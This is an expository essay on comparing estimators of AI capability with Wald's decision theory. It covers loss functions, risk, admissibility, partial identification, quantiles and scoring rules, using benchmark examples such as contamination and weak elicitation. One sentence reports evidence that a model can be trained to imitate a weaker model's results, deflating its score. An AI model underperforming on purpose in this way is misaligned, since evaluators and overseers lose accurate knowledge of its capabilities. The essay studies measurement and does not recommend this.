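# Comparing Estimators of AI Capability with Decision Theory

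## What is compared: capabilities, estimators, worlds and losses

Statistical decision theory compares procedures for acting on data when the best action depends on facts that nobody knows for certain. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed it between 1939 and 1950. In typical examples, an inspector accepts or rejects a batch of goods after examining a few of them, or a health agency decides whether to approve a drug after a trial. Similarly, someone who tests an artificial intelligence (AI) system sees how it did on some tasks and has to state how well it would do on many others.

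Developers, evaluators and forecasters estimate an AI system's capability from test results in different ways. Some report the average score, some fit a statistical model that gives certain questions more weight, and some adjust the score upwards because they suspect the test didn't bring out the system's best work. These methods produce different estimates from the same results. To judge which is more accurate, we first need to specify what quantity is being estimated, what values it could take, and how bad each kind of error would be. Decision theory combines all three in one calculation. Little published work so far applies the full calculation to AI systems, although some recent work treats parts of it quite carefully.

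### Capabilities and protocols

A test has a finite number of questions, but the claims people base on it ("it can add", "it refuses dangerous requests") cover many more. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) starts from this gap and defines capability in terms of items and tasks. An *item* is a single question, prompt or situation. A *task* is a probability distribution over items together with a judge, a rule that turns the system's output into a recorded response such as a pass, a fail or a score. To run a task once, the evaluator draws an item, lets the system answer and applies the judge. Over many runs, a system on a task produces a distribution of responses. A *capability* is any quantity that depends only on these distributions across a stated family of tasks.

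Addition is one of their examples. Each pair of whole numbers is a task with a single item, and the judge records an error when the output is not the sum. The family contains every pair, so no test can cover all of it. An evaluator could want to know different capabilities for this same family, such as the error rate on each task or only the worst error rate in the family. A system that always gets exactly one pair wrong has an error rate of zero on all the others and a worst error rate of 100%.

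The *time horizon*, a measure that forecasters of AI progress often use, fits the same definition. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it, and a system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the system's chance of success falls to one half. This single number summarises the system's behaviour over a whole family of tasks, including those that no evaluator ran.

An *evaluation protocol*, in the same framework, consists of a rule for choosing which items to give the system and a *capability estimator*, a function that takes the record of items and responses and returns an estimate of the capability. The rule may be random and may adapt to earlier answers. Two organisations can therefore disagree because they asked different questions or because they drew different conclusions from the same answers. Wu and colleagues call a protocol successful, for a tolerance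 ε and a failure rate δ, if for every system in a stated class the estimate lies within ε of the true capability with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if ε is 5 percentage points and δ is 10%, the estimate must be within 5 points of the true capability with at least 90% probability for every system in the class.

The difficulty of estimating a capability depends heavily on which capability is chosen. Random sampling is enough to estimate average performance under one known distribution of items, regardless of how the system works inside. Averages over several environments are harder to estimate. When m environments have nothing in common, the number of queries must grow in proportion to m/ε², which is no better than testing each environment separately. Overlap between the environments can reduce that number.

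An evaluator with a limited number of queries cannot, in general, accurately count a system's failures over a whole rule-like family. Suppose the family has 2³⁰ inputs, a little over a billion. One system answers all of them correctly, and another fails on a block of 201 neighbouring inputs whose location is unknown. An evaluator with a million queries has less than a one in five chance of hitting the block, so it will usually see no failures from either system. Whatever number of failures it then reports will be off by more than 100 for one of the two. Wu and colleagues prove the general version for Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates) of limited size, and say only that they expect something similar for neural networks. There are exceptions. If the evaluator knows that the system belongs to a class whose members, when wrong at all, are wrong on half of the inputs, a few random queries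 will expose the error. All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the task family completely, which evaluators of general-purpose systems often don't.

Other writers define capability differently. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that nearly every AI benchmark relies on an unstated theory of what capability is. Usually it is classical test theory, which treats the observed score as a true score plus random error and so equates capability with average performance. Item response theory, developed for testing people, instead assumes that a hidden ability θ generates the answers. In its common form, the probability of answering question i correctly is σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, bᵢ is the question's difficulty and aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. Two systems that each answer half the questions correctly can therefore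 receive different ability estimates, if one of them solved the questions with larger aᵢ. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single number with a list of skills, each either mastered or not, and allow for slips and lucky guesses. For example, computing 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a system that has mastered only one of them would have to guess.

Jo and Wilson hold that no theory on their list is strictly better than the rest. That seems right, but it makes estimators harder to rank. An estimate of average accuracy and an estimate of θ are estimates of different quantities, so we can't say which is closer to the truth until we choose the quantity we want to estimate.

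An evaluation must also specify the system. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025), which describes current practice, lists the exact version of the system and its "operational context" among the parts of an evaluation. The operational context covers the sampling settings, the tools the system may use, and its budget of tokens or queries. For estimation, the same model with and without a web browser counts as two systems with two capabilities.

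### Worlds, losses and risk

Even when everyone agrees on the quantity to estimate, its true value is unknown, and so is the process that produces the test results. For example, a score may be too high because test questions leaked into the training data. A *world*, which statisticians call a state of nature, is one possible combination of the true capability and the process that produces the results. The *state space* is the set of all worlds the evaluator considers possible.

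Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats the state space as a given that the experimenter brings to the problem. In practice, people often substitute their statistical model, which covers fewer possible worlds. Manski, an economist at Northwestern University who has done much to revive Wald's approach, objects to this substitution. When someone fits a model, estimates its parameters and acts as if the estimates were accurate, he wants the procedure's performance judged across the whole state space, including the worlds in which the model is wrong. On this view, an evaluator who fits a smooth curve of success against task length would have to ask how well the resulting time horizon performs in worlds where success does not follow such a curve.

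A *loss function* L(w, a) measures how bad it is to take action a when the true world is w. In estimation, the action is the number that the evaluator reports. Wald gives the example of deciding whether to accept or reject a manufactured lot. Let p be the unknown share of defective units in the lot and p₀ the share at which accepting and rejecting are equally good. The loss is c₁(p − p₀) for accepting a bad lot and c₂(p₀ − p) for rejecting a good one, where c₁ and c₂ can differ. Wald admitted that such losses can be hard to determine, especially when the action is to accept a scientific hypothesis. As a fallback, he used a cruder loss that is 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one.

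Much of ordinary statistics is a special case. With squared error as the loss, the risk of an unbiased estimator (one that is right on average) is its variance, so statisticians who look for unbiased estimators of minimum variance are implicitly using squared error loss. The standard that Wu and colleagues set for protocols is also a special case. If the loss is 1 when the estimate misses by more than ε and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the probability of a miss, and their definition requires this probability to be at most δ in every world.

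That average is what Wald called risk. Write X for the test result, which is random, and d for a procedure that turns a result into a report. The *risk function* is

R(w, d) = E[L(w, d(X))],

where the average E runs over all the results that the test might have produced in world w. So risk belongs to a procedure and a world together. It describes how the procedure does over many possible tests, before anyone has seen the actual one. Wald also added the expected cost of the experiment itself. This matters when one protocol uses ten times as many queries as another, and drops out when two estimators work from the same results.

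Averaging the loss is a choice that not everyone accepts. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, see no compelling reason to consider only the mean loss, and suggest also looking at quantiles, such as the loss that a procedure exceeds in only one test in ten.

### Wald's three steps

Given worlds, losses and a set of candidate procedures, Wald's method runs as follows.

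1. List the worlds. This fixes the state space, and with it the possible true values and the ways in which results could arise from them.
2. Discard the inadmissible procedures. A procedure is *admissible* if no other has a risk at least as low in every world and strictly lower in at least one.
3. Choose among the rest by some criterion. The *minimax* criterion picks the procedure whose highest risk over all worlds is lowest. *Bayes risk* is a procedure's risk averaged over the worlds, with weights from a *prior*, a probability distribution over worlds that the evaluator holds before seeing the results.

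Wald gives a small example of the second step. An experimenter takes nine measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 and wants to know whether its mean is below zero. One procedure uses the average of the nine measurements, and the other uses their median. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, unless the true mean is in a narrow band around zero, where any answer is acceptable. Inside the band the two procedures have the same risk, and everywhere outside it the average has lower risk, so we eliminate the median. This result depends on the first step, which limited the state space to normal distributions. If we add worlds in which the measurements contain wild outliers, the median will do better in some of them, and we can no longer eliminate it in favor of the average.

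A procedure that is best in every world rarely exists, because each world may have its own best action and these actions generally differ. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who in 1967 called the situations where a best rule exists "rare and uninteresting". The third step is therefore to choose among the admissible procedures. Manski and Tetenov write that eliminating inadmissible procedures, the second step, is uncontroversial, but that there is no consensus on how to choose among the rest. They add that researchers often skip the second step, since finding all the admissible procedures can be very difficult. Skipping it is mostly harmless, because if only one procedure is best under a criterion, that procedure is admissible.

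The scheme grew out of two theories that were separate in 1938, according to *Abraham Wald* (Freeman, 2008). One dealt with the best way to estimate an unknown quantity, and the other with the best way to test a hypothesis about it. Wald's 1939 paper treated both as cases of a single problem, deciding under uncertainty, and already contained the loss function, the risk function and the minimax principle. In 1945 he connected the problem with John von Neumann's theory of games by treating the experimenter as a player against Nature, which picks the world, though he conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose. His 1950 book brought the design of the experiment into the same framework.

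In 1951 Leonard Savage, reviewing the book, found minimax too pessimistic and proposed *minimax regret*, which applies the same criterion to the amount by which the loss in each world exceeds the lowest loss achievable there. The theory developed quickly over the next decade, but by the 1960s that development had ended, except among Bayesians. Manski guesses that this happened because the mathematics is demanding and because statisticians came to see their job as estimation and testing, leaving the decision to others. His own applications, from 2004 on, concern choosing between medical or social treatments based on evidence from a trial.

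### Three worlds and five reports

In a hypothetical example, a test of an AI system gives a reading of 4 hours for its 50% time horizon. The evaluator considers three worlds. In the first, the score is inflated and the true horizon is 2 hours. In the second, the score is accurate and the true horizon is 4 hours. In the third, elicitation (drawing out a system's best performance through prompting, tools or further training) was poor, and the true horizon is 16 hours. The evaluator can report 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 hours.

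The loss here is 5 for each doubling by which the report is too low and 1 for each doubling by which it is too high. These weights might suit someone who relies on the estimate to decide when a system needs safeguards. Reporting 1 hour when the truth is 16 hours is four doublings too low, so the loss is 20. If the report is 16 hours and the truth is 2, the estimate is three doublings too high and the loss is only 3.

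| Report | True horizon 2 hours (inflated score) | True horizon 4 hours (accurate score) | True horizon 16 hours (poor elicitation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 hours | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 hours | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Every other report has a lower loss than the 1-hour report in all three worlds. The 2-hour report's loss, for example, is 5 lower in each. One report *dominates* another when its loss is no higher in any world and lower in at least one, so all four other reports dominate the 1-hour report.

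None of those four reports dominates another. Reporting 2, 4 or 16 hours gives a lower loss than any other report in the world where that figure is true, so nothing can dominate those three. The 8-hour report is not best in any world, but it has a lower loss than the 2-hour report in the second and third worlds, the 4-hour report in the third, and the 16-hour report in the first two. No randomised choice among the reports dominates it either. Choosing between 4 and 16 hours with a fair coin gives expected losses of 2, 1 and 5, the same as the 8-hour report, and any other mixture that improves on these in one world does worse in another.

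A report of 1 hour would be ruled out even if the ratio of losses were not 5 to 1. As long as underestimating carries any loss, a report of 2 hours does better in all three worlds, because it is closer to the truth without exceeding it. The result does depend on which worlds are listed. If the evaluator adds a fourth world, in which the score is so inflated that the true horizon is 1 hour, the 1-hour report is the best one in that world and is no longer ruled out. Choosing among the remaining reports requires a criterion. Minimax would select 16 hours with these losses, while a Bayesian's report depends on the prior.

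The table is simpler than Wald's full problem in one respect, because it holds the reading fixed at 4 hours. It lists losses L(w, a) for single reports and contains no risk function. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University call this the "no data case" and illustrate it with a commuter who picks a bicycle, a bus or a car without knowing whether it will rain. A risk function also requires the readings that the test could have given in each world and what the procedure would have reported for each reading.

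The difference can reverse a comparison. Suppose that in the world where the true horizon is 4 hours, the test reads 2 hours a quarter of the time, 4 hours half of the time and 8 hours the remaining quarter. An estimator that repeats the reading then loses 5, 0 or 1, so its risk in that world is 5/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 1.5. An estimator that doubles the reading reports 4, 8 or 16 hours and loses 0, 1 or 2, so its risk is 0 + 1/2 + 2/4 = 1. Repeating the reading is better in the middle column of the table, where it loses 0 and doubling loses 1, but doubling is better on average over the readings because it avoids the loss of 5 when the test reads 2 hours.

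Fixing the reading does not change a Bayesian's choice. Manski points out that minimising Bayes risk leads to the same action as updating the prior on the data and then minimising expected loss. The second calculation needs only the losses in the table and the updated probabilities of the three worlds. Under minimax, however, the report with the lowest worst-case loss at a reading of 4 hours may differ from the one that a minimax procedure chosen before the test would give for that reading.

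## The worlds an estimator has to face

The first of Wald's three steps is to list the worlds. Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that Wald apparently never explained how to draw up the list. Manski treats the list as subjective, since it depends on what the decision maker believes possible.

An evaluator can start by listing the ways a score can differ from a capability and giving each a range of sizes. Suppose a system scores 60% on a very large test. In one world, it can solve 60% of the tasks and nothing distorts the score. In another, it can solve 90%, but poor prompting makes it fail a sixth of those, which leaves 75%, and a fifth of the tasks have graders that reject every answer, which leaves 60%. In a third, it can solve only 50% but finds leaked answers to a fifth of the rest, which adds 10 points. All three worlds give the same expected score, so the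 state space should include them all unless the evaluator has a reason to exclude one.

### How a score can differ from a capability

Chance matters most when a system gets only one attempt at each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests grade the fixes. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. It varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove most of the randomness from a model's output. Scores on individual tasks can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one agent earned 0 of 28 points on a task in one run and 19 in another. Chance raises scores as often as it lowers them, unless someone runs the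 test several times and reports only the best run.

A second problem is that the test may differ from the work people care about. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three software projects review AI-written patches that the automated grader had passed. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written each patch. METR adjusted for noise in the reviews by using the maintainers' verdicts on the human-written reference patches as a baseline. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The score is therefore too high as an estimate of how much usable code a system writes. Part of the gap may arise because the agents,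 unlike human contributors, could not revise a patch after feedback. A test harder than the real work would give a score that is too low.

Faulty tasks and graders usually make scores too low. Many coding benchmarks reuse tests from real projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that programmers wrote those tests to check one specific change. The tests can therefore reject other correct solutions. OpenAI found flaws in about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark it had previously recommended, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A separate audit of the whole set, in the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a flawed task can still be solvable.

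When test questions leak into the training data, scores become too high. OpenAI gave this as a reason to stop using SWE-bench Verified, which it called increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The size of the effect is hard to measure, because nobody can easily remove the questions from a trained model. It's easier to measure how much a system gains by looking up answers during the test, because the evaluator can block the look-up. When Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, did so on SWE-Bench Pro, the score of the model Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog.

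Cursor also found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. Those tasks account for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered it by only 14. If blocking changed nothing else, the model could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieval, so a copied answer does not prove that a system lacks the capability. The original score is also suspicious because, if at least 15% of the tasks are unsolvable from their descriptions, no system working from the descriptions alone should score above 85%.

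Weak elicitation makes scores too low, and its effects can compound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) starts with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and calculates that nine downgrades to the setup, of kinds common in academic evaluations, would reduce it to 9.9%. Each downgrade cuts the remaining score by about 21% on average, so no single one has to have a large effect. The 9.9% figure is more an illustration than a measurement, because only three of the nine effects were measured directly on the same benchmark and the calculation assumes that all nine multiply.

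A system may also behave differently during testing. *What Lies Beyond Perception (2026)* cites evidence that developers can train a model to imitate a weaker model's results, which would make the stronger model's score too low.

### State space and model space

A statistical model allows a set of worlds, which Manski calls its *model space*. Sometimes the modeller thinks the true world could be among them. In other cases the model is a deliberate simplification that nobody believes, so the model space and the state space have no world in common. The statistician George Box had such models in mind when he wrote that all models are wrong but some are useful.

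Manski's requirement that a procedure be judged over the whole state space applies in both cases. Statisticians have many tests for whether a model is wrong, but these don't measure how bad it would be to rely on the model, which depends on the decision and its losses.

Manski is particularly concerned with *as-if optimisation*, which means acting as though a point estimate were exact. In the earlier example with three worlds, someone who treats the test's reading of 4 hours as exact will report 4 hours, which gives a loss of 0 if the score is accurate but 10 if elicitation was poor. Different people often do the estimating and the deciding, as when researchers publish a number and managers or officials plan around it.

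People usually defend as-if optimisation with a theorem that the estimate approaches the truth as the sample grows. Such theorems assume that the model is correct, and they don't show how well the decision turns out with the sample at hand. Still, as-if optimisation can work well, as in the choice between two medical treatments after an ideal randomised trial, where it's reasonable to pick the treatment with the better average result. Manski complains that people rarely check whether their own case is like this.

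Such a check can matter a lot when results are missing. Suppose 20% of the tasks in a family crash the test environment, so the evaluator never learns whether the system solved them, and 100 of the other tasks return a verdict. The usual estimate is the average of these 100 verdicts. This works well if crashes are unrelated to whether the system could have solved the task, but long and difficult tasks may crash more often.

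Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, study an estimator that doesn't rely on this assumption. It treats half of the missing tasks as successes. If the system solved 70% of the tasks that returned a verdict, the estimate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. The system's true success rate over the whole family could be anywhere from 56%, if it fails every task that crashes, to 76%, if it would have solved them all. The estimate is the midpoint of this range. With squared error as the loss, the highest risk of this estimator over all worlds is

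¼[p²/K + (1 − p)²],

where p is the share of tasks that return a verdict and K is the number of verdicts. The first term comes from chance and shrinks as K grows. The second comes from the crashes and does not.

The table below compares the two estimators in this example by the square root of their highest risk, which is a typical error in the worst world, in percentage points.

| Estimator | Worlds where crashes are unrelated to success | All worlds |
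|---|---|---|
| Average of the verdicts | 5 | 20 |
| Midpoint | 10 | 11 |

An evaluator who checks only the worlds in the first column will prefer the average, because its worst-case error there is half the midpoint's. Over all worlds, the midpoint has the smaller worst-case error. The average is furthest off when the system solves every task that returns a verdict and none of those that crash. The estimate is then 100%, but the system solved 80% of the tasks.

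### The limits of held-out tests

Machine learning researchers usually judge a prediction method by testing it on data they held back. In cross-validation, they split the data into parts and test the method on each part after fitting it to the others. In a competition, a referee scores every entry on a hidden test set. Dominitz and Manski argue that statistical decision theory should replace both practices. A held-out test measures how a method fitted to one sample performs on data from one source. Dominitz and Manski want to know how the method would perform across all the samples that could have arisen, all the populations that could have produced them, and all the populations that someone may want to make predictions about.

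The same objection applies to comparisons of capability estimators. An evaluator could give each estimator the results on half of a benchmark's tasks and see how well it predicts the score on the other half. But if the answers to the whole benchmark have leaked, the scores on both halves will be inflated, and an estimator that repeats the inflated score will predict best. An estimator that corrects for the leak will look worse because its estimate is closer to the true capability. Similarly, if the evaluator uses the same bad prompt for both halves, both scores will be too low, and an estimator that corrects for the poor elicitation will look worse.

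Dominitz and Manski write that held-out tests "cannot yield generalizable lessons". This seems too strong, because a held-out test is good evidence of how a method will do on future tasks if those tasks are like the ones in the test. They themselves cite the statistician David Cox, who thought in 2001 that a black-box approach might be preferable to explicit modelling in such situations. But the test can't establish that future tasks will be like the ones in it, so the evaluator needs some other reason to believe this.

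Dominitz and Manski concede that the alternative takes a lot of computation. Finding an estimator's risk in a single world is fairly easy. The evaluator simulates many test results in that world, applies the estimator to each and averages the losses. Finding its highest risk across all worlds is harder because there are usually infinitely many, so the evaluator has to use a finite grid of them. Suppose the grid has ten values for the capability and five sizes for each of five sources of error. That makes 10 × 5⁵ = 31,250 worlds, and 1,000 simulated tests in each would require over 31 million simulations. Each further source of error with five sizes would multiply this total by five.

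The hardest step is searching for the best estimator among all possible ones. Dominitz and Manski know of no general method for this and say researchers have to proceed case by case. An evaluator who only wants to compare a few existing estimators can skip this step. A program by Manski and a colleague already does such comparisons for missing data. Users choose the estimator and can restrict the worlds it faces, for example by assuming that no more than 80% of the results are missing.

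### What more data cannot settle

In the example with the crashes, even a million verdicts wouldn't reveal how the system would have done on the tasks that crashed. Economists call this *partial identification*, meaning that unlimited data of the available kind would still leave a range of values possible. If such data would leave only one value, the quantity is *point identified*. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) traces the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who proposed in 1949 to ask first what someone could learn from perfect knowledge of how the data arise, and to treat the limits of finite samples as a separate problem. More observations help with the second problem, but the first requires a stronger assumption or a different kind of data.

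Elicitation has the same structure. Here, capability means the share of tasks a system can solve under the best possible elicitation. An evaluator tries several prompts and tools, and the best combination solves 30% of the tasks. If the successes are genuine, the system can solve at least these 30%. The failures are much less informative. According to *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), which examines a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, a task that every system fails may reflect a lack of the intended capability, but it may also reflect missing context, the test environment, the software around the model or the grader. Without assumptions about the other 70% of tasks, the evaluator can conclude only that the system's capability is between 30% and 100%.

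This is the same calculation as before, with failures in place of crashes. Outcomes are known for 30% of the tasks, all of them successes, and unknown for the rest. The lower end of the range can rise if the methods succeed on different tasks. For example, if the best method solves 30% of the tasks but the methods between them solve 38%, the range is 38% to 100%.

Testing on more tasks reduces sampling error. If the best method solved 30 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 21% to 39%. With 3,000 successes on 10,000 tasks, the interval would narrow to about 29% to 31%. But the upper end of the range for the capability would still be 100%, because the additional data came from the same methods.

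An assumption can narrow the range. If the evaluator believes that the best method brings out at least three quarters of what the system can do, the capability is at most 30% / 0.75 = 40%. The midpoint of the range then falls from 65% to 35%, and the largest possible error falls from 35 points to 5. All of this improvement comes from the assumption, which an evaluator could support with new kinds of data, for example by having a separate team with more time try to raise the score.

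The lower end of the range also depends on the assumption that a success shows the system can do the task. *What Lies Beyond Perception* describes it as a commonplace that tests can only bound a capability from below, but this holds only under that assumption. If up to 10 of the 30 points could come from leaked answers or lenient graders, the range widens to between 20% and 100%.

Tasks that the evaluator never ran raise a similar problem. Dominitz and Manski point out that results for some cases carry no information about other cases unless the state space links the two. A fitted curve of success against task length is a strong link, while a bound on how much the success rate can vary is a weaker one. Suppose a system succeeds on 60% of 4-hour tasks, and the evaluator assumes that it does no better on 8-hour tasks and at most 30 percentage points worse. Its success rate on 8-hour tasks is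 then between 30% and 60%. This range is wide, but the evaluator doesn't have to assume any particular curve to get it.

### The theory behind a score

The examples so far treat capability as a share of tasks, which reflects one of the theories of capability that Jo and Wilson describe. To show that every score depends on such a theory, they tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks and analysed the results under four theories.

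Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but their estimates still differed in ways that could mislead. One Qwen model was as accurate at recognising sarcasm as at deciding whether any word in a list belongs to a category, but item response theory estimated a lower ability for sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier. The two theories that divide capability into skills mostly led to similar estimates from the same answers, but not for social reasoning. One theory attributed poor film recommendations only to weak social reasoning. The other also allowed for a lack of world knowledge, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

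A theory also includes assumptions about which differences are noise. The usual assumption is that the effects of wording cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson doubt this, because the same few people typically write all the questions in a benchmark, and each question appears in only one wording. When they tried 20 rewordings of each question, accuracy differed from the original by up to 15 percentage points, and whether it was higher or lower depended on the model and the task. On a task about causal judgment, some smaller models beat larger ones from the same family on the original wording but lost to them on the rewordings. The effect was generally smaller in a brief test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, at up to about 8 points on film recommendations, so it may differ in size for current systems.

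Some developers would answer that a benchmark is an engineering tool that only needs to be quick and to correlate with whatever they want to improve. Jo and Wilson accept this use but say it still involves assumptions about which score differences are meaningful.

### How many worlds to include

An estimator looks better than it is when the evaluator considers too few worlds. If the evaluator assumes that the score is always accurate, using the score as the estimate has no error except chance, and any correction for leaks or poor elicitation only makes the estimate worse. People who propose an estimator are tempted to leave worlds out, because the worlds their own model allows are usually the ones in which their estimator does well.

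An evaluator can also allow too many worlds. If every capability from 0% to 100% can occur with every possible score, the test results carry no information about the capability. Any fixed report, such as 12% or 83%, is exactly right in some world, so the evaluator can't discard it as inadmissible. The estimator with the lowest worst-case squared error reports 50% whatever the score.

Test results alone rarely shrink the list of worlds, because most results are possible, if unlikely, in most worlds. Manski notes that data strictly rule out a world only when they could not have occurred in it. The list can shrink if the evaluator knows how large each error could be. An evaluator who blocks access to the internet and to a project's history, as Cursor did, can drop the worlds in which the system looks up answers there. Evaluators can also use measurements on other systems, such as METR's gap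 of 24 points, as a guide to how wide a range to allow, although applying them to a new system requires a further assumption.

The evaluator can also check how large the state space must be before the preferred estimator changes. In the crash example, let d be the largest difference the evaluator considers possible between the system's success rates on tasks that crash and tasks that return a verdict. The average of the verdicts has the lower worst-case risk until d reaches about 48 percentage points, and above that the midpoint does. To choose between these two estimators, the evaluator only needs to know whether a difference of more than about 48 points is possible.

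## What each loss function asks an estimator to report

The crash example used squared error, and the example with three time horizons used a loss that penalized underestimates five times as much as overestimates. After a test, an evaluator is usually still unsure of the true capability but has to report a single number, and the best number to report depends on the loss.

Suppose that after a test, the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the true time horizon is 2 hours, a 50% chance that it is 4 hours and a 20% chance that it is 16 hours. For each possible report, the evaluator can average the loss over these three cases, weighted by probability, and choose the report with the lowest average. Bayesian statisticians define their estimates this way, as Robert and Rousseau (2018) explain in *On Bayesian Data Analysis*.

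### Means, medians and quantiles

Write Y for the unknown true value and x for the report. The expected squared error is

E[(Y − x)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − x)².

The variance doesn't depend on x, so the best x is the mean, E[Y]. In the example, this is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 5.8 hours.

*Pinball loss* charges c_under for each unit by which the report is too low and c_over for each unit by which it is too high. Suppose the evaluator raises the report by a tiny amount. If the truth is above x, this saves c_under per unit, and otherwise it adds c_over per unit. Raising the report therefore pays as long as c_under × P(Y > x) is larger than c_over × P(Y ≤ x). The two sides balance when

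P(Y ≤ x) = c_under / (c_under + c_over).

A *quantile* is the value that Y stays at or below with a given probability. When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, pinball loss is proportional to the absolute error. The report that minimizes expected loss is then the 1/2 quantile, which is the median. When underestimates are penalized five times as heavily as overestimates, the best report is the 5/6 quantile.

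In the example, the probability of a horizon of 4 hours or less is 80%, just short of 5/6 (83.3%), so the best report is 16 hours. If the evaluator moved 5 percentage points of probability from 16 hours to 4, the best report would fall to 4 hours. Quantiles can jump like this when only a few values are possible.

| Loss | What it asks for | Best report in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | median | 4 hours |
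| Squared error | mean | 5.8 hours |
| Pinball loss, 5 to 1 | 5/6 quantile | 16 hours |
| Squared error, with underestimates counted five times | 5/6 expectile | 10.3 hours |
| Error as a percentage of the truth | a median that gives small values more weight | 2 hours |
| 1 if the report is off by more than an hour, otherwise 0 | midpoint of the likeliest two-hour window | 3 hours |

An *expectile* generalizes the mean in the way a quantile generalizes the median. Percentage error favors low estimates because it is capped at 100% for underestimates but has no limit for overestimates. Under the loss in the last row, the best estimate is 3 hours, which has an 80% chance of being within an hour of the true horizon, even though the evaluator is certain that the horizon is not 3 hours.

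Pinball loss has the same ratio of 5 to 1 for small and large errors. *LINEX* (short for linear-exponential) is a smooth loss that becomes more lopsided as errors grow. If the report is d doublings too low, with d negative for an overestimate, the loss is

e^(kd) − kd − 1,

where a larger k makes underestimates costlier. With k = 1, a report that is one doubling too low loses 0.72 and one that is a doubling too high loses 0.37. For errors of three doublings, the losses are 16.1 and 2.05, so the ratio rises from about 2 to about 8.

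The best report under LINEX is (1/k) ln E[e^(kY)], with Y measured in doublings. If the uncertainty about Y follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, this is ks²/2 above the mean. The best report under 5-to-1 pinball loss is the 5/6 quantile, which is 0.97s above the mean. Because the LINEX margin grows with s² rather than s, it is smaller than the pinball margin when the evaluator is fairly sure and larger when the evaluator is very unsure. For a distribution centred on 4 hours with a standard deviation of one doubling, the best report is 5.7 hours under LINEX with k = 1 and 7.8 hours under pinball loss. With a standard deviation of two doublings, the best reports are 16 and 15.3 hours.

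### Acting on a threshold

Some users of an estimate only need to know whether a capability exceeds a threshold, for example because a developer has promised extra safeguards above it. Let P be the probability that it does, c_false the cost of acting when the capability is below the threshold, and c_miss the cost of not acting when it is above. The expected cost is (1 − P) × c_false if they act and P × c_miss if they don't. They should therefore act when

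P > c_false / (c_false + c_miss).

If the loss is 5 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, they should act when P is above 1/6. In the example, P is 20% for a threshold of 8 hours, so they should act even though there is an 80% chance that the horizon is below the threshold.

The probability of exceeding a threshold is above 1/6 exactly when the 5/6 quantile is above the threshold. An evaluator who publishes the 5/6 quantile therefore gives the right answer to everyone whose losses are 5 to 1, whatever their threshold. The mean (5.8 hours) and the median (4 hours) would have misled them, since both are below the 8-hour threshold. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) illustrate the same rule in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* with a bettor who loses his stake if an outcome stays at or below a threshold and makes a profit if it goes above. If the profit would be five times the stake, he should bet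 exactly when his 5/6 quantile for the outcome is above the threshold.

People who weigh misses and false alarms differently need different quantiles. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right one is the 20/21 quantile. An evaluator who writes for many readers would therefore do better to publish several quantiles or the whole distribution.

### Proper scoring rules

An evaluator can report the probability that a capability exceeds a threshold instead of a number of hours. A loss for such reports is a *proper scoring rule* if reporting one's true probability minimises the expected loss.

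Absolute error is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. If the evaluator believes the probability is 20%, reporting 20% gives an expected absolute error of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, but reporting 0% gives only 0.2. The squared error of a probability, known as the *Brier score*, is proper. In the same example, reporting 20% gives an expected loss of 0.16, and reporting 0% gives 0.2.

*Log loss* is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is infinite if that probability was zero.

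Both losses can be understood as averages over threshold decisions that differ in how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Ehm and colleagues explain that the Brier score weights all values of c = c_false / (c_false + c_miss) equally, while log loss weights them by 1/(c(1 − c)). A decision in which a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (c = 0.01) therefore counts about 25 times as much under log loss as one in which the two are equally bad, so log loss suits evaluators who care about decisions where one error is much worse than the other.

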